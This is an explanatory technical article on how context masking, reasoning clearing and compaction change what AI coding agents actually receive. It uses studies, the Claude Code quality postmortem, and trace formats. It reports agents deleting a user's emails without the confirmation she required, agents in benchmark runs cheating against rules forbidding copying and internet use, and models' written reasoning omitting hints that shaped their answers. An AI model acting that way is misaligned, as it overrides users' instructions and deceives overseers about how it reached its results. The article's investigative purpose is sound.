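Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) call this observation masking in *The Complexity Trap*. At turn *t*, with a window of *M* turns, the model gets a placeholder for the result of turn *i* if *i* < *t* − *M*, and the full result otherwise. The paper uses a window of 10. In the earlier example, the model read a result at step 8 and answered at step 20. It had the full result through step 18 but only a placeholder at steps 19 and 20, because 8 < 19 − 10.

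SWE-agent's rule for masking old results depends only on the turn number, whereas Anthropic's depends on the size of the prompt, the tools involved and possibly a minimum amount to clear. So a reader with SWE-agent's complete history and window setting can work out which results were masked at any step without a report from a server.

Working out what the model saw is easier still if the trajectory file, SWE-agent's log of a run, stores the messages sent at each step. A reader can check whether it does by looking at turn 12 of any masked run with a window of 10. If the file has a separate message list for that turn, the list will have a placeholder where the result of turn 1 was. If the file has only one sequence of actions and results, the reader has to apply the masking rule by hand.

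Lindenbauer and colleagues note that, besides applying the window rule, SWE-agent removes failed attempts from the history when the model makes a syntax error and tries again. A reconstruction based on the window alone could therefore include attempts that the model could no longer see. If the agent later repeats one of those errors, it may appear to have ignored a mistake that was no longer in its context.

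### How well agents work with old results masked

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether agents suffer from losing old results. They ran SWE-agent on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified with three treatments of the history. One left it complete, one masked results outside a window of 10 turns, and one had a model summarise 21 turns at a time while leaving the latest 10 unchanged. Each run could last up to 250 turns. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem:

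| Model | Complete history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

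Masking was the cheapest treatment in four of the five configurations, and in all but one it cost about half as much as keeping the complete history. Summaries solved more problems than masking in three configurations, but never by more than one percentage point. Masking saves so much because tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn in the team's preliminary tests. It also needs no extra model calls, while writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost per problem.

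Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that both methods cut costs without significantly reducing the share of problems solved, but their table contains an exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with masking, a drop they mark as statistically significant. In the other four configurations, masking's effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 2.8, with margins of error of 3 to 4 points on each figure. There is better evidence that masking does as well as summaries than that it doesn't reduce the share of problems solved.

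The right window size also depends on the harness. On 50 of the problems, the team tried masking in OpenHands, another coding agent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 10-turn window that had worked best in SWE-agent performed far worse there, and masking matched summaries only after they widened the window to 58 turns. They suggest that OpenHands needs a larger window because it keeps the failed attempts that SWE-agent removes, so ten turns contain less useful information. The study didn't test Anthropic's default of three tool uses, which is smaller than either window but takes effect only in long prompts.

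Masked content can also return to the agent's context. The team tried combining the two methods. The agent works with masked results until 43 turns have built up beyond the latest 10, and a model then summarises the older turns from their unmasked text. The summary could therefore bring back a line that the agent lost at turn 19, and a reader who stopped at the placeholder would wrongly conclude that the agent never got it back.

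All the experiments used programming tasks and models from 2025. Lindenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that long tool results favour masking and that the findings may not carry over to agents whose tools return short answers. An average over 500 problems also cannot show whether a missing result caused a particular wrong answer. An investigator can test that by repeating the final model call several times with the cleared result restored and several times without it. If the model usually answers correctly only when it has the result, the clearing probably caused the error.

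## Reasoning dropped from requests: the Claude Code fault of March and April 2026

Context editing can also remove the model's own reasoning. Claude can write out its reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before it answers or calls a tool. Claude Code normally sends this reasoning back with later requests, so the model can see why it made an edit or ran a command. For 15 days in March and April 2026, a bug made Claude Code tell the API to discard most of this reasoning in some sessions. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

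The main source is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April 2026. It traces two months of complaints to three changes:

| Change | In force | Models | Where a saved request would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The `effort` parameter |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The `context_management` field |
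| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The system prompt |

The last column is inferred from where each setting belongs in a request. Only the second change removed anything from the model's history. The API worked correctly throughout, because it followed the instructions Claude Code sent.

### What the change was meant to do

The change was meant to save money when a user returned to an old session. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the problem in a reply to the Hacker News user 6keZbCECT2uB. In an active conversation of N messages, the cache covers all but the newest one. After the session has been idle for an hour, the cache has expired and the API has to process all N messages again. In an extreme case, a user who returned to a 900,000-token session would use a significant share of their rate limit with one message.

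Cherny's team first tried advising users on social media and adding a tip inside the product to clear old conversations. It then tried leaving out old tool results, old messages or old reasoning. Leaving out reasoning "performed the best", according to Cherny, who gave no figures.

The resulting design used the API's `clear_thinking_20251015` edit with `keep` set to 1. `keep` sets how many recent assistant turns retain their reasoning, and Anthropic's documentation requires it to be above zero. Claude Code was supposed to send this edit once, after an idle hour, and then return to sending the full reasoning history. Because of the bug, it also sent the edit with every later request from the same running process.

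### One session, turn by turn

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to correct the dates on a company's invoices. In its first turn, Claude reasons that it must not change a shared date function because the payroll code also uses it. R1 stands for that reasoning, R2 for the reasoning in the second turn, and so on. Each row except the last shows the first request of a turn.

| Request | What happens | Reasoning in context, as intended | As it happened |
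|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | The user reports the wrong dates | None | None |
| Turn 2 | The user asks for a fix | R1 | R1 |
| Turn 3 | The user asks for tests | R1, R2 | R1, R2 |
| Turn 4, after 70 idle minutes | The user asks for the same fix on receipts | R3 | R3 |
| Turn 5 | The user asks Claude to remove duplicate code | R1–R4 | R4 |
| Turn 6 | The user asks for a full test run | R1–R5 | R5 |
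| Turn 7 | The user adds a message while the tests are running | R1–R6 | R6 at most |
| Turn 7, second request | Claude has reasoned again and called another tool | R1–R7 | R7 |

The two versions are the same up to turn 4. At turn 5, Claude sets out to remove duplicate date code without R1 in its context, and may rewrite the shared function it had decided to leave alone. Someone reading the conversation would then see an agent break a rule it had worked out itself. If Claude had also stated the rule in a reply to the user, the rule would still be in its context, because this edit removes only reasoning.

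Anthropic describes cases like turn 7 as compounding the problem. A message sent during tool use started a new turn, so Claude lost even the reasoning behind the work in progress. The postmortem doesn't specify which request dropped it. Under the documented rule, R6 should survive the first request of turn 7, because it is the latest reasoning, and disappear once Claude has reasoned again. By the second request, Claude is working from the test results without the reasoning that led it to run the tests.

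The table is partly uncertain because the postmortem says the API kept only the most recent "block" of reasoning, while Anthropic's documentation counts turns, and one turn with several tool calls can contain several blocks. The difference doesn't affect the example, where each turn has a single block. In a turn with 12 blocks, the difference would determine whether Claude kept all 12 or just one.

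The intended column is also based on a literal reading of "full reasoning history", which makes the design look odd. Bringing back R1 and R2 at turn 5 would change an early part of the prompt, so the API would have to process most of the conversation again, and the saving would last for only one request. Claude Code could have avoided this by leaving R1 and R2 out permanently and raising `keep` by one each turn, so that turn 5 had R3 and R4. Anthropic doesn't discuss this. On either reading, the bug removed reasoning that the design would have kept.

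### Why the cause was hard to find

Anthropic was already investigating complaints in early March, before this bug existed. The lower effort setting had been in place for three weeks when the bug appeared on 26 March, and the two overlapped until 7 April. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

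Neither the company's own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the faults at first. The evaluations probably missed this bug because an evaluation usually starts each task in a new session and runs it without a break, so the session never sits idle for the hour that triggers the bug. The code had also passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests.

Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to detect. One was an internal change to message queuing on the server. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, and Anthropic says it "suppressed this bug in most CLI sessions" (those in the command-line version), so staff who tested the public build missed it too.

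Claude Code's source offers a possible explanation. The code became public on 31 March, when Anthropic accidentally included a file that exposed it in a software update, as Engineer’s Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* recounts. Zhang, in *Micro-Compaction*, quotes the function that builds the clearing instruction. It has three outcomes:

- In normal use, it tells the API to keep all reasoning.
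- After an idle hour, it tells the API to keep one turn.
- If Claude Code is hiding the reasoning from the user, it sends no instruction about reasoning at all.

If the third outcome is what Anthropic means, the display change prevented the bug in most command-line sessions, and the reasoning there stayed in context. The users at risk would have included those who had turned the display of reasoning back on. This is an inference, because the postmortem doesn't explain the mechanism. Zhang explains the third outcome by saying that hidden reasoning contains nothing the model can see. That conflicts with Cherny's statement on Hacker News, posted as bcherny, that the setting changes only the interface and not the reasoning itself.

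The function that Zhang quotes works as designed. It receives a flag for the idle case and acts on it, so the error was probably in the code that set the flag and failed to reset it. *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, by finisky, also describes the idle rule without mentioning the fault. Someone reading only the code that builds the instruction would find nothing wrong with it. Anthropic's later test of its automated code reviewer fits this. With access to all the relevant code repositories, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not when it ran on Opus 4.6.

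The available records first led Cherny to suspect a different cause. In early April, again posting as bcherny, he reported on five transcripts that users had submitted. Telemetry showed that every request was set to high effort, which ruled out the effort default. In the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service, it had produced no reasoning. He suspected adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how long to reason. That may have been a real and separate problem, although the postmortem doesn't list it. But his evidence covered only the reasoning Claude produced in each turn, so it could not show how much earlier reasoning Claude had received.

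Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April in version 2.1.101. The company calls idle sessions a "corner case". They may be rare overall, but some users return to them often. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions he had left open for an hour or more, and estimated that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions affected.

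### The signals that existed

The first sign of the fault came from users. Anthropic says it was able to diagnose the fault because of users who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples. In the largest user study, Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she found Claude had moved from researching before it edited towards editing first, and that it was reasoning less deeply.

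Such a pattern is consistent with the bug but can't identify it, since lower effort could produce the same shift. One detailed user analysis, which Cherny answered as bcherny, dated a 67% drop in reasoning depth to late February. This bug didn't cause that drop, because the faulty change came a month later.

The other two signals were cache misses and usage limits that ran out faster than users expected. Removing a block of reasoning invalidates the cache from that point on. If Claude has read 40,000 tokens of files since the removed block, the API has to process those 40,000 tokens again at the higher price. Each time Claude produced newer reasoning, the bug removed the block before it, so the misses continued for the rest of the session. Anthropic believes this explains the separate complaints about usage limits but doesn't present the link as proven. A cache miss was normal on the first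 message after an idle hour, but further misses on the messages that followed were unusual.

Local transcripts were much weaker evidence. Cherny warned that they contain no raw reasoning when Claude Code hides it from the interface, and that this had probably distorted the user analysis. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes finding a reasoning block in his own session logs with a 600-character signature and no text. The signature contains the encrypted reasoning, and only Anthropic has the key. For some newer models, Anthropic presents this as a privacy measure, since a leaked transcript then doesn't reveal the reasoning.

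Even if the reasoning in the local file had been readable, it would not have shown which reasoning the model still received, because a block could remain in the file after the model had stopped receiving it, as with cleared tool results. None of these accounts establishes that a user could see from a local transcript which reasoning was missing from the requests.

### The field that would have exposed the fault

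The most direct evidence would have been `cleared_thinking_turns`, a number in the API's report of the edits it applied. This is an inference from Anthropic's documentation, and the postmortem doesn't mention the field. In the session above, a correct version of Claude Code would have produced a count of 2 at turn 4, for R1 and R2, and no clearing afterwards. The faulty version should have produced these counts, if each covers all the reasoning missing from that request:

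| First request of | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Turn 5 | None | 3 |
| Turn 6 | None | 4 |
| Turn 7 | None | 5 |

A simple monitoring rule could have flagged any session that reported cleared reasoning on two turns in a row without another idle hour between them, since such a session was behaving wrongly. If the rule had been applied to all sessions, nobody would have needed to guess that idleness was the trigger or judge the quality of Claude's answers. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic stored this number for Claude Code sessions.

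The saved request would have been nearly as good, because the edit for reasoning has no size trigger, unlike the one for tool results. A `keep` of 1 in the request for turn 5 means that R1, R2 and R3 are gone. Anyone comparing two successive requests would have seen the instruction repeated.

Someone who has only an old transcript can still check whether the bug could have affected the session. The session must have run on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 between 26 March and 10 April, in a version before 2.1.101, and must have been idle for more than an hour before the decision in question, which the timestamps should show. It also matters whether the user restarted Claude Code, because a restart would presumably have reset the faulty flag. If Zhang's code explains the suppression, the reader also needs to know the user's display setting. A session that meets all these conditions may have lost its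 earlier reasoning, but the transcript alone can't confirm it.

On other models, missing reasoning may be the default behavior rather than a fault. Anthropic's current defaults keep all reasoning for Opus from version 4.5 and Sonnet from version 4.6, but only the last turn's reasoning for earlier versions of both. An application that runs Sonnet 4.5 with default settings therefore leaves the model with roughly as much of its earlier reasoning as the bug left Sonnet 4.6.

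This affects how far a reader can trust a model's account of its own earlier actions. If the user asks at turn 6 why Claude changed a file at turn 2, Claude can see the change and the conversation around it, but not R2. It therefore has to infer a plausible reason, much as an outsider would, rather than remember the decision, though its answer may still be correct.

Restoring R2 would help, but it would not guarantee a true account of Claude's decision at turn 6. Anthropic research quoted in the discussion under bcherny's comment tested whether models mention hints they used to reach their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A complete record of the reasoning in context can show what text Claude had when it acted, but the reasons written there may omit something that influenced the decision.

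## History replaced by a summary: compaction in agents and provider APIs

Clearing removes parts of a history and leaves the rest unchanged, while compaction usually replaces the history with a summary that a model writes. The agent then works from that summary. Readers can't tell from the stored history what the summary contained, so they need the summary itself.

### From the full history to the summary

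Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, describe the process with a short notation. *H* is the history, *C* is the compactor (usually a language model with a prompt that asks for a summary), and *C(H)* is the compacted context. There are four steps:

1. The harness counts the tokens in *H* and starts compaction when they reach a set fraction of the model's context limit. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and a fraction of 0.8, this happens at 102,400 tokens.
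2. The harness sends *H* to the compactor with a summary prompt. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything that would help to continue the task, such as its state and the next steps. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, sets fixed headings, including one for the user's constraints and preferences.
3. *C(H)* replaces *H* in the context.
4. The agent continues, and the next model call carries *C(H)* and the new message.

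When the context fills up again, the text to summarise starts with the earlier summary. Summarising the full original history each time would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that summarising 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for a single user query. Most agents therefore store the raw history but send the model only the compacted version.

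Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish selection, which keeps some of the original items, from generation, which can produce text that appears in none of them. Truncation and clearing are selection, apart from the markers they leave. Summarization is generation. Selection can drop a condition the user set, but a summary can also contain statements that were not in the source, including a new task. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act yet. The summary gave the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

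A reader also can't recompute a summary the way they can reapply SWE-agent's masking rule to a stored history. Running the summariser again may produce different text, because model output is usually sampled with some randomness and the provider may have changed the model since. If nobody saved *C(H)*, a reader can only guess from the history and the prompt what the model saw.

### What the provider returns

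When a provider compacts on its own server, what the developer can read depends on the provider and the route:

| Route | What comes back | What the developer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | A `compaction` block | The summary |
| OpenAI, during a response | An encrypted compaction item | That compaction happened, and where |
| OpenAI, separate compaction endpoint | An encrypted item, often with some of the original messages | Only those original messages |
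| OpenAI through LiteLLM | An ordinary response | Nothing about the compaction |

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two forms of compaction. In one, threshold compaction, the API decides when to summarise and returns the summary in a block, which the application appends to its history with the rest of the response. On later requests, the API drops everything before that block. As with context editing, the saved request therefore still contains text that the model doesn't receive, but the block shows where the dropped text ends and contains the summary that replaced it.

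The message list in the request that crosses the compaction threshold contains the full history, but the API compacts that history during the request and, according to Anthropic, continues the response from the compacted context. Someone who treats the saved request as the input for that answer will wrongly assume that the model still had the full history when it answered.

In on-demand compaction, the application itself requests the summary and puts the block into the message list. It can do this while the agent keeps working. If it requests the summary at step 30 and swaps it in at step 33, steps 31 and 32 still used the full history, so the log has to record when the swap happened.

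OpenAI calls its compaction item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A user in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quoted an earlier version of the documentation, which said that compaction kept all the user's messages word for word and replaced the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item. The current guide says only that the new window can include items from the old one. In the example response in OpenAI's reference, a readable user message comes before the encrypted item. Someone reading such a window can check the user's instructions but can't tell whether anything from a particular tool result survived.

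The next request doesn't supply the missing information. If the application appends each response to its own list, the list may still hold all the old items, although the latest compaction item now carries the context the model needs. If the application instead refers to the previous response by id, it sends only the new user message.

Compaction can also change which tools the model has. With OpenAI's automatic compaction, the encrypted item keeps tools that the developer added during the conversation, but if the developer triggers compaction explicitly, the item omits them and the application has to supply them again. An agent that stops looking up support tickets after an explicit compaction may no longer have the lookup tool.

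An investigator can't decrypt the item but can send it back to the model with a question. OpenAI's sample code does something similar when it compacts a conversation about a trip to Kyoto and then asks which city the trip is to. The same method could test whether an item still carries a rule about deleting emails. The answer would be weaker evidence than a readable summary, because the model may guess details that aren't in the item or overlook some of its contents.

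Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction endpoint with questions of this kind. They put 15,000 items in the context and said that the compacted context would only be used to answer whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were wrong almost as often as random guesses, and the researchers used a control experiment to trace the errors to information lost in compaction. An agent that has read a long list of files or customers can have to answer much the same question, though few tasks need a summary to preserve 15,000 separate facts.

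An evaluator can choose between readable and encrypted compaction without noticing. Inspect's recommended setting is `CompactionAuto`, which, according to UK AISI, uses the provider's own compaction if there is one and otherwise writes a summary. With an OpenAI model, it therefore puts an encrypted item in the model's input. `CompactionSummary` avoids this and also leaves the system and input messages unchanged. Inspect retains the full history in either case.

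### LiteLLM: one history in the log, repeated compaction at OpenAI

LiteLLM lets an application request compaction in Anthropic's format whichever provider the application uses. For most OpenAI models, LiteLLM translates the request into OpenAI's compaction setting. The response it returns for these translated requests has no compaction block, so the application gets no sign that the history was compacted. The application sends the full history again with the next request, and OpenAI compacts it again.

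Suppose the threshold is 80,000 tokens and the history has reached 90,000 at request 40. OpenAI compacts it, and the model answers from the shorter version. The client adds the answer and a new tool result to its own copy and sends 93,000 tokens at request 41, which OpenAI compacts from the beginning. The client's log shows a history that grows from 90,000 to 93,000 tokens, but the model received neither version in full. The only hint on the client's side is the compaction setting in its requests, which doesn't prove that compaction took place.

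Each compaction here starts from the original text rather than from the previous summary, as is usual, so a detail that one compaction drops can return in the next. The model might lack a rule at request 40 and have it again at request 41, and the client's log would not show the change. A copy of OpenAI's raw response, taken before LiteLLM translates it, should contain the encrypted item, which would show when compaction happened but not what the model still had.

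For many other providers, LiteLLM does the compaction itself and leaves a much better record. It calls the operator's chosen summary model, puts the summary in the system message and sends it with only the latest user question. The response then includes the readable summary and an `applied_edits` entry with the summary's token counts. If the summary call fails, LiteLLM forwards the original conversation and adds an error to that entry. A program that counts every entry as a compaction would therefore include some requests where the model received the full conversation.

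Two requests to the same OpenAI model in one session can leave different records. If a request sets stop sequences (strings at which the model should stop writing), LiteLLM routes it through OpenAI's chat completions interface and writes the summary itself. An operator who wants readable summaries throughout can use a LiteLLM setting that sends all requests to OpenAI models through that interface.

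### How many of the user's constraints survive

A summary can be good enough for the agent to continue the task but omit the user's conditions on how to do it. Wang and colleagues call these conditions side constraints. They are instructions, such as "show me the draft before sending anything", that apply until the user changes them or their scope ends. Omitting one doesn't change the task, but the agent could then do things the user had ruled out.

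Their first experiment is based on a public incident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails although she had told it to confirm first. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the constraint "don't act until I tell you to". At 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the history with the Pi prompt. A scripted message then asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The team ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five versions of that message.

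No agent deleted anything before compaction. The summary included the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. After compaction, agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was included (8%). In the other 47 sessions without the constraint, agents deleted no emails, so someone who looked only at the inbox would not have noticed that the constraint was missing.

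When the user repeated the constraint right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Deletions may have continued in those sessions because the summary described deletion as the task.

The larger test, ConPACT, uses 15 constraints, three in each of five categories: actions, information the agent may disclose, working process, preferences between equally good answers, and the form of the output. It inserts them into histories of about 100,000 tokens from three sources: WildChat for ordinary chats, Hermes Agent for tool use, and OpenResearcher for long research runs. With 50 histories per source, each compactor was tested on 750 cases per source. By default, the constraint appeared once, in the first user message.

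The main comparison covered six compactors. Recent-5 keeps only the last five turns, and LLMLingua-2 deletes less informative tokens. The other four each paired an open-weight model with a summary prompt: gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, and Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B each with the Anthropic prompt. A separate test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini used 20 histories of about 220,000 tokens per source, which gave 300 cases in each scenario.

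On average, the compactors kept 17% of the inserted constraints. Recent-5 and LLMLingua-2 kept practically none, which for Recent-5 follows from its design, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint was present and agreed with a human annotator in all 50 cases the annotator checked.

Several things affected the result:

- On Hermes Agent histories of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. It fell as the histories grew.
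- Models generally kept constraints better if they came late in the history, close to the summary prompt.
- Emphatic wording helped. With gpt-oss-120b and the Anthropic prompt, retention on Hermes Agent rose from 9.1% for a plain constraint to 24.1% for one that the user called important and applied to the rest of the session.
- Every compactor kept constraints on the working process least often.

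Summaries often dropped constraints even when the prompt asked for them. The Pi prompt has a heading for constraints, but its best retention rate on Hermes Agent was 38.3%. Even after the team added an instruction to the Anthropic prompt to preserve every constraint, retention on WildChat stayed below 40%.

To measure later compliance, the team asked the model a question with two possible answers, one of which respected the constraint. They also tested the model on the full history without the constraint, and on the summary with the constraint added at the end. The second of these gives the upper bound. "Effective retention" is the share of the possible improvement that survives compaction:

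effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) ÷ (upper bound − compliance without the constraint)

If a model complied 50% of the time without the constraint, 54% after compaction and 98% at the upper bound, effective retention would be (54 − 50) ÷ (98 − 50), or about 8%. The 50% baseline is subtracted because a model can choose the right answer by luck or habit.

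The proposed remedy preserves constraints without relying on the summariser. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message, extracts any constraints and adds them to a list. After compaction, the harness appends the list to *C(H)*. The table shows averages over the compactors in each scenario. Every value in the first column is below 17%, probably because these averages leave out GPT-5.4-mini.

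| Scenario | Constraints kept in summary | Constraints kept in list | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with list added | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| OpenResearcher | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| WildChat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

With the summary alone, compliance was barely above 50%. Adding the list of constraints brought it close to the upper bound and took at most 13 seconds of processing per history. The list would also help an investigator, because it's a readable record of the constraints in the model's context even when the summary is encrypted. A harness that pins constraints also needs a way to remove them, or the agent will keep waiting for an approval the user has already given.

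The inserted constraints are a hard test on WildChat, where an average history joins about 128 separate conversations and a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first as out of date. This can't explain the losses on OpenResearcher, where each history is a single run. The team also collected 126 constraints that were already present in GitHub issues and in the coding runs that followed from them. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these. Recent-5 kept 17.5%, a larger share than it kept of the inserted constraints, because agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked.

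### Why the task score can stay the same

Compaction mostly doesn't ruin long tasks, even though summaries lose this much. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents replicate research papers; in ProgramBench, they rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation; and in PostTrainBench, they train a small language model further. The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average.

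The threshold barely affected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 or more. No other method of compaction beat the ordinary summary, not even saving the entire history to a file that the agent could read later. Each configuration was run only twice per task, and the results on PostTrainBench varied too much to support a conclusion.

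In the same runs, summaries omitted rules from ProgramBench's prompt, which forbids copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that derives from or wraps the original. OpenCode's summary replaces the message that contains these rules, so they stay in the context only if the summary repeats them. The summary prompt includes an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, but summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

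Across the models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. A summary based on an earlier summary can't restore a rule that the earlier one dropped. The average may also have risen partly because only some runs lasted that long. If most of the late summaries came from the GPT models, which dropped more rules from the start, the average would rise even without further loss.

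Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to where the information is stored. An agent that loses track of its progress can check its own files, and the goal usually survives because the summariser needs it to describe the next step. But a rule against using the internet exists only in the prompt, and the agent can continue without it. The score counts passed tests, so it doesn't fall when the rule disappears, and it may rise if the agent then copies the original program.

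Two runs could both pass 70% of the tests, even if one agent had all three rules throughout while the other lost the internet rule at its second compaction and later downloaded the original's source code. A reader of the second run's stored history would find the rule in the first message and the download hundreds of steps later, and conclude that the agent knowingly broke the rule. The summaries would show that the rule was no longer in the agent's context.

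In these experiments, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so losing the rules in compaction can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have led agents to omit the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

Their check of real coding sessions found smaller losses than ConPACT. In 44 Claude Code sessions from the SWE-chat collection, the next summary kept 81% of 269 user constraints (75.5% with a second judge model). Over a third of the constraints described features of the software, and summaries dropped only 6.2% of those, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. ConPACT's 17% is therefore a poor estimate for an ordinary coding session, where constraints often describe the product and may have come up recently.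 But both studies found heavy losses among instructions that limit the agent's behaviour.

The harness could preserve rules in the opening prompt by keeping that message word for word, as Inspect's summary setting does. This wouldn't protect instructions that the user adds later.

### Replaying the next actions with and without the summary

A final score also hides small mistakes that the agent corrects. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), a Salesforce-funded study, examined the first few actions after each of 590 compactions. These came from TRACE, a dataset released by Nokia Applied Research and unrelated to the logging framework of the same name. The agent was minimax-m3, working on everyday tasks in simulated apps.

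For each compaction, the Nokia data contains two sets of replays from the same rebuilt state. The agent continued with the context from before the compaction in one set, and with the summary and the last turn in the other. Each set has three or five replays of up to five actions each. The main measure is how many of the first three actions, on average, caused an error or repeated an earlier call. This number was higher with the summary in 344 of the 590 cases (58%), and the average increase over all cases was 0.35 actions.

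In one case, an agent reading payment requests with its full context asked for the next page, found it empty and continued, with no errors or repeated calls in its first three actions. When the agent had the summary instead, four of five replays tried to use program variables that the summary described but that no longer existed, then fetched the first page again. An agent can recover from this and still finish the task, so the final score may not change.

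The 58% is only a rough estimate of how often compaction does harm. Pakhomov and Nijkamp replayed each case only a few times, so the results depend heavily on chance. When they split each case's replays into halves, the halves agreed only 55% of the time on whether the summary led to more, fewer or equally many wasted actions. The context window was also 4,096 tokens, far smaller than in current coding agents. From the second compaction onwards, the "before" context already began with an earlier summary.

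The study tested whether a harness could predict which compactions would do harm, and found that it mostly couldn't. The best of the simple rules fixed in advance blocked 16% of all compactions and 21% of the harmful ones. Blocking 16% of compactions at random would have avoided about 16% of the harmful ones.

The replay test for a cleared tool result also works for a summary, but only if the harness saved the context from before the compaction and the exact summary that replaced it. Replaying with a newly generated summary would test a different input from the one the model saw.

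## What a standard trace contains: OpenTelemetry and GitHub workflow logs

The logs described so far each have their own format. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that lets programs from different makers record traces, metrics and logs in a common way. A trace consists of spans, each of which is a timed record of one operation with named values called attributes. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define a span for each model call and another for each tool call.

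Because OpenTelemetry records tool calls and model calls in separate spans, a reader could compare a tool's result with the model's next input. But its conventions leave out the text of both by default, so it is often missing. The conventions also have no field for what the harness did between receiving the result and calling the model.

### The content fields

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns them to spans. Six of them hold the text and tools that matter here:

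| Attribute | Span | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Model call | The chat history given to the model |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Model call | Instructions sent separately from the chat history |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Model call | The tools available to the model |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | Model call | The model's replies |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Tool call | What the tool received |
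| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Tool call | What the tool returned |

OpenTelemetry makes all six opt-in because prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, so recording them raises storage costs and can conflict with privacy rules. It says recording the text on spans is suitable mainly for testing before release. For production, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference on the span, but a standard way to write that reference is still on its to-do list. Someone investigating a mistake in a live system may therefore find only names, times and token counts, or a reference that only the application's developers can interpret.

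No attribute on the list records that a harness shortened, cleared or summarised a result. There is also no operation name for compaction, so a model call that writes a summary would look like any other `chat` span. A developer can add a custom attribute for such changes, but general-purpose software won't be able to interpret it. Nothing on the list resembles the log entry that Shah and Kathrotia propose for each change to the context.

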